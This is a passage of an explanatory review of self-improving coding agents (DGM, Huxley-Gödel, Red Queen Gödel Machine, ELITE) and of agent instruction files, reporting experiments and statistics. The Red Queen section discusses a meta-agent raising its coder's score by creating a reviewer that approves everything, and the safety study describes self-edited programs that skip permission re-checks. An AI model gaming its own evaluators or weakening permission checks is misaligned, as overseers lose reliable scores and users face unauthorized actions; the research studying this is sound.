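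An edit that removes the cause of a failure should repair that failure more often than a randomly chosen failure, unless all the failures have the same cause. This is He's answer to the possible objection that a general edit should not be expected to favor its target, and that the test therefore holds DGM to a standard it was not designed to meet.

 A task can fail for two reasons at once, and an edit that correctly removes one of them will look like a miss.

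DGM's designers also wrote a few standing goals, such as producing fewer empty patches, which the system sometimes assigns in place of a failed task. Of all attempts, 8 of 25 with the empty-patch goal led to a working agent with fewer empty patches, compared with 22 of 101 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Counting only working agents makes the goal seem much more effective than it was, because every working agent made under it produced fewer empty patches, and the many attempts that never led to a working agent are left out.

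### How selection can raise the score

The average edit in the main SWE-bench run raised the score by 1.1 points. With the fixed editor the average was −0.7, and without an archive it was +0.1. Of the 58 tasks on which He could compare parent and child, a typical DGM edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6. Some of those flips would have happened if the same agent had been tested twice, but that is still a high rate of regressions for a net gain of one task.

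The changes in score had a standard deviation of 7.2 points in the main run. In the run without an archive it was 3.3 points, which he used as an upper estimate of evaluation noise. Removing that noise leaves a real spread of √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points. With a spread that wide, agents can improve substantially even if edits don't help on average. If the edits' true effects are centered on zero, about one in six makes an agent at least 6.4 points better than its parent, and five edits of that size in one line of descent would take an agent from 20% to 52%.

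He simulated this 2,000 times for each SWE-bench run, using edits with an average effect of zero, DGM's rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, and the noise level and rate of broken agents seen in the logs.

| Run | Observed best score | Median simulated best | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 |
| Fixed editor | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 |
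| No archive | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 |

The simulation shows that selection among edits of mixed quality is enough to explain all three results. But its settings come from the same runs it reproduces, so it doesn't show that this is what happened. The noise estimate is also a weak point, because agents in the run without an archive stayed near 20%, where most tasks are too hard for them and scores vary little. Better agents probably have noisier scores, and if so, the real spread between edits is smaller than 6.4 points.

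The overlap between the first two rows also makes the ablation's 11-point gap on SWE-bench weak evidence by itself. A single run with a fixed editor could easily have reached 50%, and a single run of full DGM could have stopped at 39%.

The final agent's improvement is still real. The simulated edits have real effects, some good and some bad, and the archive lets the system keep building on the good ones. The gain on Polyglot confirms that the SWE-bench run produced something useful. But He's analysis weakens the claim that the system improved by understanding its failures.

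*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* also suggests that good self-edits are hard to identify by reading them and much easier to identify by running the edited agent. It describes a system that predicts from the text of a self-edit how well the edited agent will do. The predictions were only loosely related to the measured results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Even so, using them to decide which edits to test, and then keeping the agent with the best measured score, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57.4% to 65.2% on held-out Polyglot exercises, averaged over twelve runs.

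### What is left of compounding improvement

Zhang and colleagues, like Robeyns and colleagues, expect an agent that gets better at coding to also get better at improving itself. The size of the gains in the public logs shows no sign of this. Edits by high-scoring parents raised the score no more than edits by low-scoring ones, and the average change fell by about 2 points for every 10 generations. That decline doesn't prove that the agents became worse editors, because an agent that already solves half the tasks has fewer left to gain and more to lose.

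The clearer difference is in viability, the share of attempts that yield a working agent.

| | Agent edits itself | Starting agent makes every edit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, whole run | 49% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, first half | 43% | 42% |
| SWE-bench, second half | 55% | 23% |
| Polyglot, whole run | 75% | 23% |

On SWE-bench, the starting agent and the agents editing their own code produced working versions at nearly the same rate at first. As the agents changed, the starting agent broke them more and more often, while the self-editing agents kept producing versions that ran. One plausible reason is that the starting agent still had to overwrite whole files as the code it edited grew longer and more complicated.

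Self-editing alone doesn't guarantee this advantage. In the run without an archive, the agent also edited itself, but Zhang and colleagues report that only 32.5% of its attempts worked, the same share as with the fixed editor. That agent never got much better than the first one. The advantage may therefore depend on the editor having improved. This would be a modest form of compounding, in which better agents produce fewer broken child agents. A direct test would give early and late agents the same code to edit and compare the results.

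This form of compounding is also limited, because from a starting rate of 43% the number of working agents per attempt can grow by a factor of at most 2.3. Any further acceleration would have to come from better edits. Later systems try other ways to find better edits. According to Ren and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by how their descendants perform, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine, announced in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), changes the evaluators along with the agents.

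He's results about DGM come from one pair of 2024 models and runs of at most 80 rounds. Each agent was tested once, and most of the Polyglot agents attempted only 10 tasks. A newer model might diagnose failures much better than o1 did, but the logs can't show whether it would.

### Experiments with the failure in plain view

To test whether edits can be directed at all, He showed the model that writes the edit the failed question and its correct answer. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of written instructions. The same model revised the instructions after seeing one failure. This setup removes the step in DGM where information about the failure is lost, although the questions are not coding tasks.

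Here, 14 of the 27 working revisions corrected the model's answer to the question they targeted, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the overall score fell by 19 points on average, and only 4 revisions raised it. On average, a revision corrected about 10 of the 37 questions the model had been getting wrong and made it fail about 44 of the 143 it had been getting right.

More than half of the broken answers failed because the model ran out of space or gave the answer in a format the scoring program didn't recognize. Most revisions had rewritten the line in the original instructions that required short reasoning and a final answer in a fixed format. With more space and more lenient scoring, the loss shrank to about 10 points, so the revisions also made the reasoning itself somewhat worse.

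He then planted bad rules in the instructions, which lowered the starting score from 79% to 53%. One rule was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. From this lower start, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average, because removing one bad rule corrected many answers at once.

Another planted rule told the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the scoring program expected "5". In 12 cases the model saw such a failure and had to explain it, but none of the 12 revisions fixed the problem. In six of them the model blamed itself for not following the rule, though it had followed it, and two revisions made the rule stricter. A reviewer that only checked whether the diagnosis sounded reasonable could have approved them.

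A second study used separate questions for the final test and put the answer format where the model couldn't edit it. For Qwen3-4B, showing the failed question itself led to a repair 20 percentage points more often than showing a different failure from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the advantage was 7 points and could be due to chance. Qwen's revisions now broke only 5 to 7% of the correct answers, but on instructions without planted faults they still didn't improve the final test score.

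The study also included an agent that answers questions about a shop by writing short Python programs, with bugs planted in its helper functions. The model's edits raised the score on unseen questions by 11.2 points when it was told which function to repair. The gain was 4.4 points when it could rewrite everything and had to find the fault itself, and about half of those rewrites changed nothing. For these small models, finding the right place to edit was a large part of the problem.

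He also let the loop run for eight steps, keeping an edit only if the score on a separate set of questions didn't fall. With the planted rounding rule, accuracy on the final test rose by 13 to 15 points. GEPA, an established method for improving prompts, did equally well. Without a planted rule, none of these methods gained as much as one point. This suggests that a self-improving agent gains most when many of its failures share one fixable cause. DGM's crude file editor was probably such a cause.

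### Unsafe programs that stay in use

Selection by score is also weak when the conditions behind the score change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small programs that check whether an action is permitted before carrying it out. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them run more efficiently, and the experiment used DGM's own functions to choose parents and update the archive.

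A program can save money by storing the fact that a user has permission and checking again only when the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed every test. The experimenters then added a condition in which someone else could withdraw the permission without changing the token. The programs that relied on the stored permission went on acting without permission, while the original program, which checked every time, remained correct.

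In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using the same unsafe program through round 100 because its old score still ranked it first, even though the archive contained a correct alternative. When the experimenters reran the tests and updated the stored scores, no run ended with a program that was unsafe on those tests, although the final programs in 3 of the 48 runs still failed on new combinations of events. All 22 cases came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two editing models, so the rate may not apply to other models.

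Which programs the system retested also mattered. In a related experiment with 72 runs, 22 unsafe programs stayed in use when the system retested only the programs chosen as parents, while none did when it retested the program that was about to run, at least on the original tests.

Many systems keep the current program when they reject every proposed replacement, so a program can stay in use even after failing an up-to-date test. This rule is sensible only if the current program works. In all 14 cases where the current program and both proposed repairs failed, the rule left an unsafe program running, while going back to the original program would have been safe.

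Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program. Of 42 unsafe programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the current code, compared with one after six rounds of editing the original. Stronger editing models narrowed this gap. Self-editing was still beneficial with these precautions. Programs that passed the full tests at every step cut running costs by over 43% on average, excluding the cost of the tests.

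The experiments depend on a correct original program and tests that detect unsafe behavior, and a general coding agent may have neither. DGM's published runs didn't have this particular problem, because their benchmark tasks never changed. But DGM tests each version and stores the score, so anyone using its archive to choose an agent for real work would need to rerun the tests whenever the rules of that work changed.

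## The Red Queen Gödel Machine and other ways to judge an edit

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) judge a self-edit by running the edited agent on benchmark tasks. These runs take a lot of compute, and the agent's current score may be a poor predictor of how good its later versions will be. Several systems published in 2026 judge edits differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the results of its descendants, the Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the reviewer along with the coder, and ELITE chooses edits without task scores.

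### From proofs to tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite of its code is beneficial before making it, and it contains a program that searches for the proof. The proof must account for the time the search takes and any further rewrites the new code might make. If the machine's assumptions about the world are correct, it never accepts a rewrite that lowers its expected future reward.

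*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that such proofs can be intractable to find. For a coding agent, it is hard to see what the proof would look like, because the value of a new prompt depends on how a model with billions of weights will respond to it and on tasks that nobody has assigned yet. But coding agents have an advantage over Schmidhuber's machine, which runs only once, without resets. Experimenters can reset a coding task and run it again, so they can estimate the effect of an edit instead of proving it.

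A benchmark score covers only the tasks the new agent has just attempted, while a proof covers everything the agent will go on to do, including its later self-edits.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) tries to recover some of this long view. Its central measure pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

CMP(a) = successes in the clade of a / (successes + failures in the clade of a)

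CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Suppose agents B and C have the same parent, and each has produced two children.

| Agent | Own results | Children's results | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20, 7 of 20 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| C | 9 of 20 (45%) | 13 of 20, 14 of 20 | 36 of 60 (60%) |

B performs better than C, but C's children perform better than B's. To pick the next parent, HGM draws a random number for each agent from the distribution Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures), using the counts for the agent's whole clade, and selects the agent with the highest number. C's number is higher than B's about 95% of the time. If the draw used only each agent's own results, B's number would be higher about 82% of the time. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

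HGM also separates making agents from testing them. DGM runs every new version on at least 10 tasks, whereas HGM tests one agent on one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. After N tests, HGM makes a new agent if N^0.6 is at least the number of agents so far, so it has about 55 agents after 800 tests.

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems, starting each from the same agent, with 800 tests each. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. Two Qwen models did the same jobs on Polyglot.

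| | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solves about two more tasks than DGM on each benchmark, which is well within the noise. The time saving is much larger, although part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

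Better evidence for HGM's measure is its correlation with the best score among an agent's descendants. On the SWE-bench tasks, this correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.44 for SICA's measure and 0.29 for DGM's. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's lead over SICA is smaller (0.51 to 0.44), though it remains large on Polyglot.

In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the best agent on the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in Verified. It solved 40.1% of them, 11 tasks more than the starting agent, which solved 34.8%. SWE-agent, a scaffold written by people, solved 39.6% with the same model. The paper's claim of "human-level" agent design therefore means that HGM matched a good existing scaffold.

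Other teams have rerun parts of this work. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* tested HGM's rule for choosing parents with two models on two benchmarks, twelve times in each case. On held-out tasks, the resulting agents beat the starting agent by 3.7 to 6.6 points on average. This is good evidence that a search using the rule finds better agents, but the experiment left out HGM's one-task-at-a-time testing and didn't compare the rule with DGM's.

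### Comparing agents before editing them

DGM and HGM usually base each edit on one failed attempt, and He's analysis of DGM's logs found no sign that the edits fixed the failures that prompted them. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's search but gives the model more attempts to compare. Some edits start from one agent's attempts at two tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness. Others start from two agents' attempts at the same task. If only one agent succeeded, the failing agent studies what the other did differently and adapts the idea to its own code.

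With 200 tests each, the Mendel version raised a small Qwen model from 50.8% to 93.2% on about 60 Polyglot tasks, while Liu and colleagues' run of HGM reached 77.9%. Removing the comparisons across tasks lowered the Mendel score to 79.7%, and removing the comparisons across agents instead lowered it to 74.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel version beat HGM by only three tasks out of 60.

The agents that evolved on Polyglot then attempted SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, without further changes. The starting agent scored 16.7%, the HGM agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%. Each search took 40 to 96 hours on eight H100 processors, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge limited how many searches they could run. The scores also don't measure whether the edits repaired the failures the model was shown. He's method could test this.

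### A reviewer that changes during the search

All these systems use a fixed test to judge the agents. This is a problem when the test is slow or agents learn to exploit it, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, June 2026) lets the search improve the judge as well as the agents. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

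A reviewer in this system is a language model assigned to pass or fail a code patch, accept or reject a paper, or grade a mathematical proof. Each reviewer starts as one model call with a short instruction. Every version in the archive is a shared workspace with a reviewer, a coder (or a writer of papers or proofs) and a meta-agent. The meta-agent writes the self-edits and can change all three, including itself, but not the code that runs the search and keeps score.

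The reviewer judges the patches or papers that an edited agent produces, not the self-edits themselves, and its verdicts count toward that version's score. For code, the results of real tests count too. The archive serves as memory, since the meta-agent can read its ancestors' edits, working notes and results on a few training tasks. The search selects versions by their performance on separate tasks that the meta-agent never sees.

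The search is divided into epochs. During each epoch, one fixed reviewer judges every agent's work, so the scores remain comparable. The meta-agent keeps editing coders and reviewers throughout, but a new reviewer can take over only between epochs. An epoch ends when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, so chances to replace the reviewer become rarer as the search goes on.

To take over, a new reviewer must do better than the current one on a ground-truth check, a fixed set of examples whose correct answers are known. Code reviewers have to predict which of a set of proposed code changes were accepted and which were rejected. Paper reviewers have to match conference decisions, and proof graders have to match human marks. With S correct and F wrong answers, a reviewer's score is the 5th percentile of

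Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

which is a cautious estimate of its true accuracy. A reviewer with 16 correct answers out of 20 scores 61.5%. A challenger with five out of five scores only 60.7%, because five examples are weak evidence, so the current reviewer stays. The rule is still looser than a test of statistical significance. Any margin is enough to win, and the best of many challengers will often owe part of its score to luck.

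When a new reviewer takes over, the system deletes the old reviewer's verdicts but keeps results that didn't depend on that reviewer, such as those from code tests. It judges old agents again only when the search returns to them. If the old verdicts were kept, an agent could stay near the top because a more lenient reviewer had rated its work highly.

### Results on code

Iacob and colleagues compared the Red Queen Gödel Machine with a version of HGM's search that also has an editable meta-agent but keeps its evaluators fixed. On Polyglot, with GPT-5.5 and 12,288 evaluations per run, the Red Queen agent solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks and the baseline agent solved 116, a difference well within the noise.

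The clearer benefit may be lower token use. The Red Queen search needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to overtake the baseline's result, because a reviewer reads a patch once while a coding agent works through many steps. But the counts stop when a run first reaches its eventual best agent, and someone running the search wouldn't know then that no better agent would follow.

The code reviewers became more lenient in some respects as the Polyglot search went on. The first replacement was told to pass a patch when the evidence was balanced, and the third was told not to invent problems just because it couldn't see the rest of the project. Ninety percent of the accepted self-edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer both use. One made the agent try again when the model's output was unreadable, which could help either role.

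A later experiment used GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks in full code repositories. The Red Queen agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the baseline solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. Iacob and colleagues also compared the reviewers' verdicts with real test results, which shows how well the ground-truth check predicts useful reviewing. Almost all reviewers accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed, so their verdicts were nearly useless.

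Only the last reviewer, which had the highest score on the ground-truth check, could tell good patches from bad. On 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, while the earlier reviewer accepted 85%. It also accepted far fewer of the passing patches, 47% compared with 89%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passing and on failing patches, was 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

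The winning coder appeared after only three changes of reviewer, before any reviewer could tell good patches from bad. So the reviewers' verdicts probably did little to produce it. The reviewers may still have helped, because the winning line of agents seems to have used reviews when revising its own patches.

### Results on papers and proofs

The largest gains came in writing papers, where no test exists. Four automated reviewers accepted on average 21.8% of the baseline writer's papers and 40.5% of the best Red Queen writer's. Finding that writer took five times as many tokens as the baseline, but another writer from the same run reached 38.8% with about as many tokens as the baseline. One of the four reviewers was the Red Queen system's own, but the gain remains when it is excluded, with averages of 25.7% and 43.7%. No human expert read the papers, so the writers may only have become better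 at producing papers that language models accept.

The proof results depend on which grader scores them. On 20 olympiad problems, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 across three automated graders, compared with 4.07 for an existing human-designed system. The Red Queen system's own grader gave the prover 4.95 points, while the other two gave it 3.85 and 4.20. Averaged over only those two, the human-designed system is slightly ahead. The Red Queen prover still scores higher than the baseline prover with all three graders, although the differences are small for only 20 problems.

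The system can correct a biased judge, as it did in paper reviewing. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The Red Queen search collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. But it agreed with only 80% of real conference decisions, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer. The method also assumes that every AI-written paper in the collection deserved rejection, which nobody checked.

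Iacob and colleagues report one main run of each system in each domain. None of the later papers covered here reran the Red Queen system, so it isn't clear how much these results would vary from run to run.

### What the ground-truth check prevents

No published run removes the ground-truth check, so its effect has not been measured directly. But the same meta-agent edits both the coder and the reviewer that scores it, so it could raise the coder's score simply by creating a reviewer that approves everything. Such a reviewer would do badly on the ground-truth check.

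The closest experiments changed other parts of the system. They used paper writing and a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Super.

| Run | Papers accepted by the run's own reviewer | Reviewer's accuracy on the ground-truth check |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| No collection of AI-written papers | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| Old verdicts kept | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| Reviewer never replaced | 100.0% | 78.2% |

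The accuracy figures in the first three rows are too uncertain to tell apart. When the reviewer never changed, by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's papers. A reviewer that accepts everything can't guide further improvement, even if it was useful at the start. When the system kept old verdicts, it replaced a reviewer, brought the old one back, and eventually stopped replacing reviewers as outdated scores piled up.

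The check also depends on the quality of its examples. Iacob and colleagues warn that reviewers can drift if the known answers are noisy or biased, and that even a good set ties the reviewer to the judgments it contains. Reviewers can also pass the check by beating a weak predecessor, as several did with DeepSWE while still being nearly useless.

### Choosing edits without task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a method that uses no task scores in the loop. A model reads the agent's source code, proposes seven improvements, and builds each one separately from the same parent, which gives seven working alternatives.

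The same model reviews the results. It looks for changes that complement each other, overlap, conflict, add needless complexity or are unfinished. It then writes a new edit to the parent that combines the changes it considers useful and compatible, rather than picking a winner. Automatic checks test whether the new agent compiles, can call its tools and gets through a basic run. If it fails, the parent stays. Memory is a short record of earlier edits and the reasons for them.

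Ren and colleagues ran ELITE, DGM and HGM three times each with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, starting from the same agent. DGM and HGM used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, while ELITE had no access to any of the three benchmarks.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
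| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

ELITE came close to the other two methods on the tasks used for the search and did better on the benchmarks that none of them had used. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, it fell further behind on Pro, scoring 45.6% to DGM's 50.0%, but still led on the other two benchmarks.

Much of the 25-point gain without any feedback was probably easy to get. In one run, Ren and colleagues tested the first seven alternatives afterwards, and six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. Almost any sensible edit helped, which fits the earlier evidence that DGM's starting agent had an obvious weakness. The other one passed the automatic checks but solved only two of the 60 tasks. The combined agent scored 81.7%, below the best alternative but far above the broken one.

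A stronger test used Claude Opus 5.5 and started from mini-swe-agent, an established human-written scaffold. One run raised the score from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70% to 78% on Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot.

Without the automatic checks, the average score fell to 59.4% on Pro and 45.3% on Polyglot, below where the agent started. Selecting by test score could still produce a better agent for a particular benchmark. In one run, a variant tested all seven alternatives on 30 Pro tasks in each round and kept the best. It reached 91.7% on Pro but scored 62.0% on Polyglot, below ELITE's average.

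ELITE can also accept an edit that makes the agent worse, because it never measures task performance. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined in detail, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score on Pro, though the score ended at 86.7%. The paper appeared on November 17, 2026, so other teams have had little time to repeat its experiments. Its runs of HGM aren't an independent replication, because five of its authors also worked on HGM.

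### Predicting an edit's score before running it

ELITE relies on a model's reading of the code. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, the October 2026 work whose predictions were only loosely related to measured results, uses a statistical model instead. Each search first tests 96 trial edits, four times each on 16 tasks. It converts the text of each edit into eight numbers, e, and fits a linear formula:

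predicted score = w · (parent's score, e) + b

The model then proposes eight edits in each of 24 rounds, and the system runs only the one with the highest predicted score. In the first round all eight have the same parent, so the formula compares only the edits themselves. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chosen edit scored 60.1% on held-out Polyglot tasks, compared with 57.4% for the first proposal. With GPT-4o the figures were 25.2% and 22.2%. Even a weak prediction can therefore be better than an arbitrary choice.

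The advantage over choosing parents by HGM's rule was smaller. The table gives averages over twelve runs, with the same number of tests for each method. HumanEval+ is the HumanEval benchmark with more thorough tests.

| Model and held-out tasks | Starting agent | HGM's rule | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
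| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Using predicted scores did better every time, but often only slightly. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.9 to +4.7 points, so the two methods may be equally good there. All twelve runs also come from one team.

Predicting scores mostly moves testing to the start of the search rather than removing it. On Polyglot, each search used 6,144 of its 9,280 tests to measure the 96 trial edits. A longer search would use those measurements for more rounds, but the formula would then have to predict scores for edits to agents less and less like the ones it learned from.

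## Review comments stored as rules on a production platform

In the earlier systems, software decides which self-edits to keep. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a loop in which engineers make that decision, for coding agents working on a commercial platform of more than 35 services. An agent writes code and goes through a checklist, then a person reviews the result. If an accepted review comment points to a mistake that could happen again, the comment becomes a written rule that every later session loads.

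The system stores the rules in an instruction file, a plain-text document that a coding tool reads at the start of each session. Many projects have one, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. This file is the system's main memory. The model and the model's surrounding code stay the same.

### From a comment to a rule

One rule began when an agent set up a new HTTP client (the component a service uses to send web requests) for calls inside the platform's network, but left it off the list of clients allowed to reach internal addresses. A human reviewer noticed the omission. The platform uses the list to protect against server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attack in which an outsider tricks a server into contacting internal systems.

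The engineer who received the comment then had to judge whether the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere. A typo would need fixing but not a rule. This mistake could recur with any new client, so the comment became rule 17.

| Field | Rule 17 |
|---|---|
| Category | Architecture |
| Origin | Human reviewer of a pull request (a proposed code change) |
| Scope | New HTTP clients for internal calls |
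| Constraint | Add the client to the approved list |
| Reason | Without an entry, the security policy causes failures at run time |
| Checklist item | 9 |
| Added | February 28, 2026 |
| Traced to | The comment about the missing entry |

In the next session, the agent loads the rule before starting work. If it sets up another client and forgets the list, item 9 of the checklist should catch the omission before a person sees the code. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty report seven later sessions without this error, but they don't describe item 9 catching an omission in any of them. The agent may have followed the rule from the start, or none of those sessions may have needed a new internal client.

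Engineers can reword a rule while keeping its number. They keep the more specific of two overlapping rules, but rarely delete a rule outright. Changes should go through pull requests so the team can settle conflicts and trace each rule to its origin. In practice, the file had only two committed revisions, and the rest of its growth happened in local copies.

At the start of each session, an automatic validation step checks that the instruction file has all its sections, agent and skill definitions have the right structure, scripts exist, and reference documents carry dates, which it uses to flag old ones. These checks cover form, not meaning, so they can miss contradictions between rules. Rule 1 required code to dispose of every object of a certain type after use, while rule 8 forbade this for HTTP clients from a shared factory. People found the contradiction during a code review and narrowed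 rule 1.

Another rule looks wrong as published. It requires "not A and not B and not C" where an agent had written "not A or not B or not C", which Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty describe as always true. The agent's condition is always true only if A, B and C can't all hold at once, for example when each tests whether the same variable equals a different value. An agent that applied the rule more widely could break correct code, and the file would still pass validation.

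### Four weeks of results

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, both at Microsoft, measured their own deployment. Their data cover four weeks, 11 recorded sessions, and 36 code reviews from six repositories.

| Outcome | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral rules | 18 | 5 at the start |
| Code standards | More than 15 | 3 at the start |
| Checklist items | 15 | 0 at the start |
| Rules specific rather than general | 14 of 18 | 6 of 10 after week 1 |
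| Repeats of nine corrected errors | 0 in 74 "session-exposures" | None |
| Review comments on mechanical errors or style | 5 of 36 | None |
| Review comments on architecture, interfaces or performance | 24 of 36 | None |
| Lessons that carried over to another repository, tool or type of task | 9 of 15 | None |

These results show that the loop is workable. Two interfaces used the same file, and the accumulated rules took up about 6,250 tokens, less than 5% of a 128,000-token context window. Of the 18 behavioral rules, seven came from human reviewers, four from automated review tools, and seven from production errors and the agents' own analysis.

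The main result, the absence of repeated errors, is much weaker than it looks. The 74 exposures count each corrected error once for every later session, whether or not the agent had a chance to repeat it. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for writing code, and they account for at most 36 of the exposures. The other sessions included code reviews and incident investigations.

Rare errors can also fail to recur by chance. If an agent without any rules makes a certain error in one session out of ten, it will avoid that error for eight sessions in a row 43% of the time. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge that they had no control group and call the result observational. They propose a trial in which agents with and without the rules work on the same tasks.

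Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, ran a small trial on a personal repository, replaying five past failures with and without their fixes, three times each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the old failure didn't recur with or without the fix. Anyone who only counted recurrences would have credited all three fixes with preventing the failures. In the fourth task, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation when an automatic check was missing, and the check stopped this error every time it was present.

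The evidence that reviewers shifted their attention from small errors to design has a similar gap. The reviewers reported this change themselves, and few of the 36 comments concerned small errors, but there is no count of such comments from before the rules were introduced.

### Controlled tests of instruction files

Other experiments compared agents with and without an instruction file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of agent and model on 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks and on 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects that already had instruction files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used up to 17 tasks from three projects, with three runs per condition. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and Mohsenimofidi, 2026) measured time and token use on 124 pull requests.

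| Experiment | Author of the file | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite | Model | −0.5 points | Cost up 20% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, less popular projects | Model | −2 points | Cost up 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, less popular projects | Developers | +2.4 points | Cost up by at most 19% |
| Khatri, Claude Code | Project | +2.2 points | No clear change overall |
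| Khatri, Codex | Project | −2.0 points | Time within 4% |
| Lulla and colleagues | Project | About the same | Median time down 29%, output tokens down 17% |

None of the measured changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. With so few tasks, Khatri's experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a change as large as 30 points, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

The files did change how agents worked. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents ran the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Agents with a file also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost.

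On one project, Khatri found that Claude Code took nearly a quarter less time when the instruction file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, it ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. This tentative result, from five tasks, suggests that the experiments disagree about cost because an instruction file can either prevent a slow mistake or give the agent more to do.

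The number of tasks solved is also a poor measure for many of the Microsoft rules, because they often concern conventions that a benchmark's tests wouldn't check. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance instead. It took corrections that users had given to coding agents and tested six models on 19 later tasks with 29 checks. Agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks without any rules and 55.0% with all the rules in context as text. Compliance reached 70.1% when the system also checked the agent's work against the rules that applied.

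In a second experiment, simulated users corrected agents on one set of tasks and gave no corrections on the next. The full TellOnce system learns rules from corrections and checks them where it can. On one benchmark, it reduced the share of applicable preferences that GPT-5.6 Sol violated from 100% without memory to 39.2%. The model's task score hardly changed.

Agents follow instructions unevenly in real projects too. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 2,053 instructions with the code changes agents made under them. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant change and 37.3% in no relevant change. These figures are rough because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, and about three in ten of the scripts that measured compliance were faulty.

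### Whether rules lose force as they accumulate

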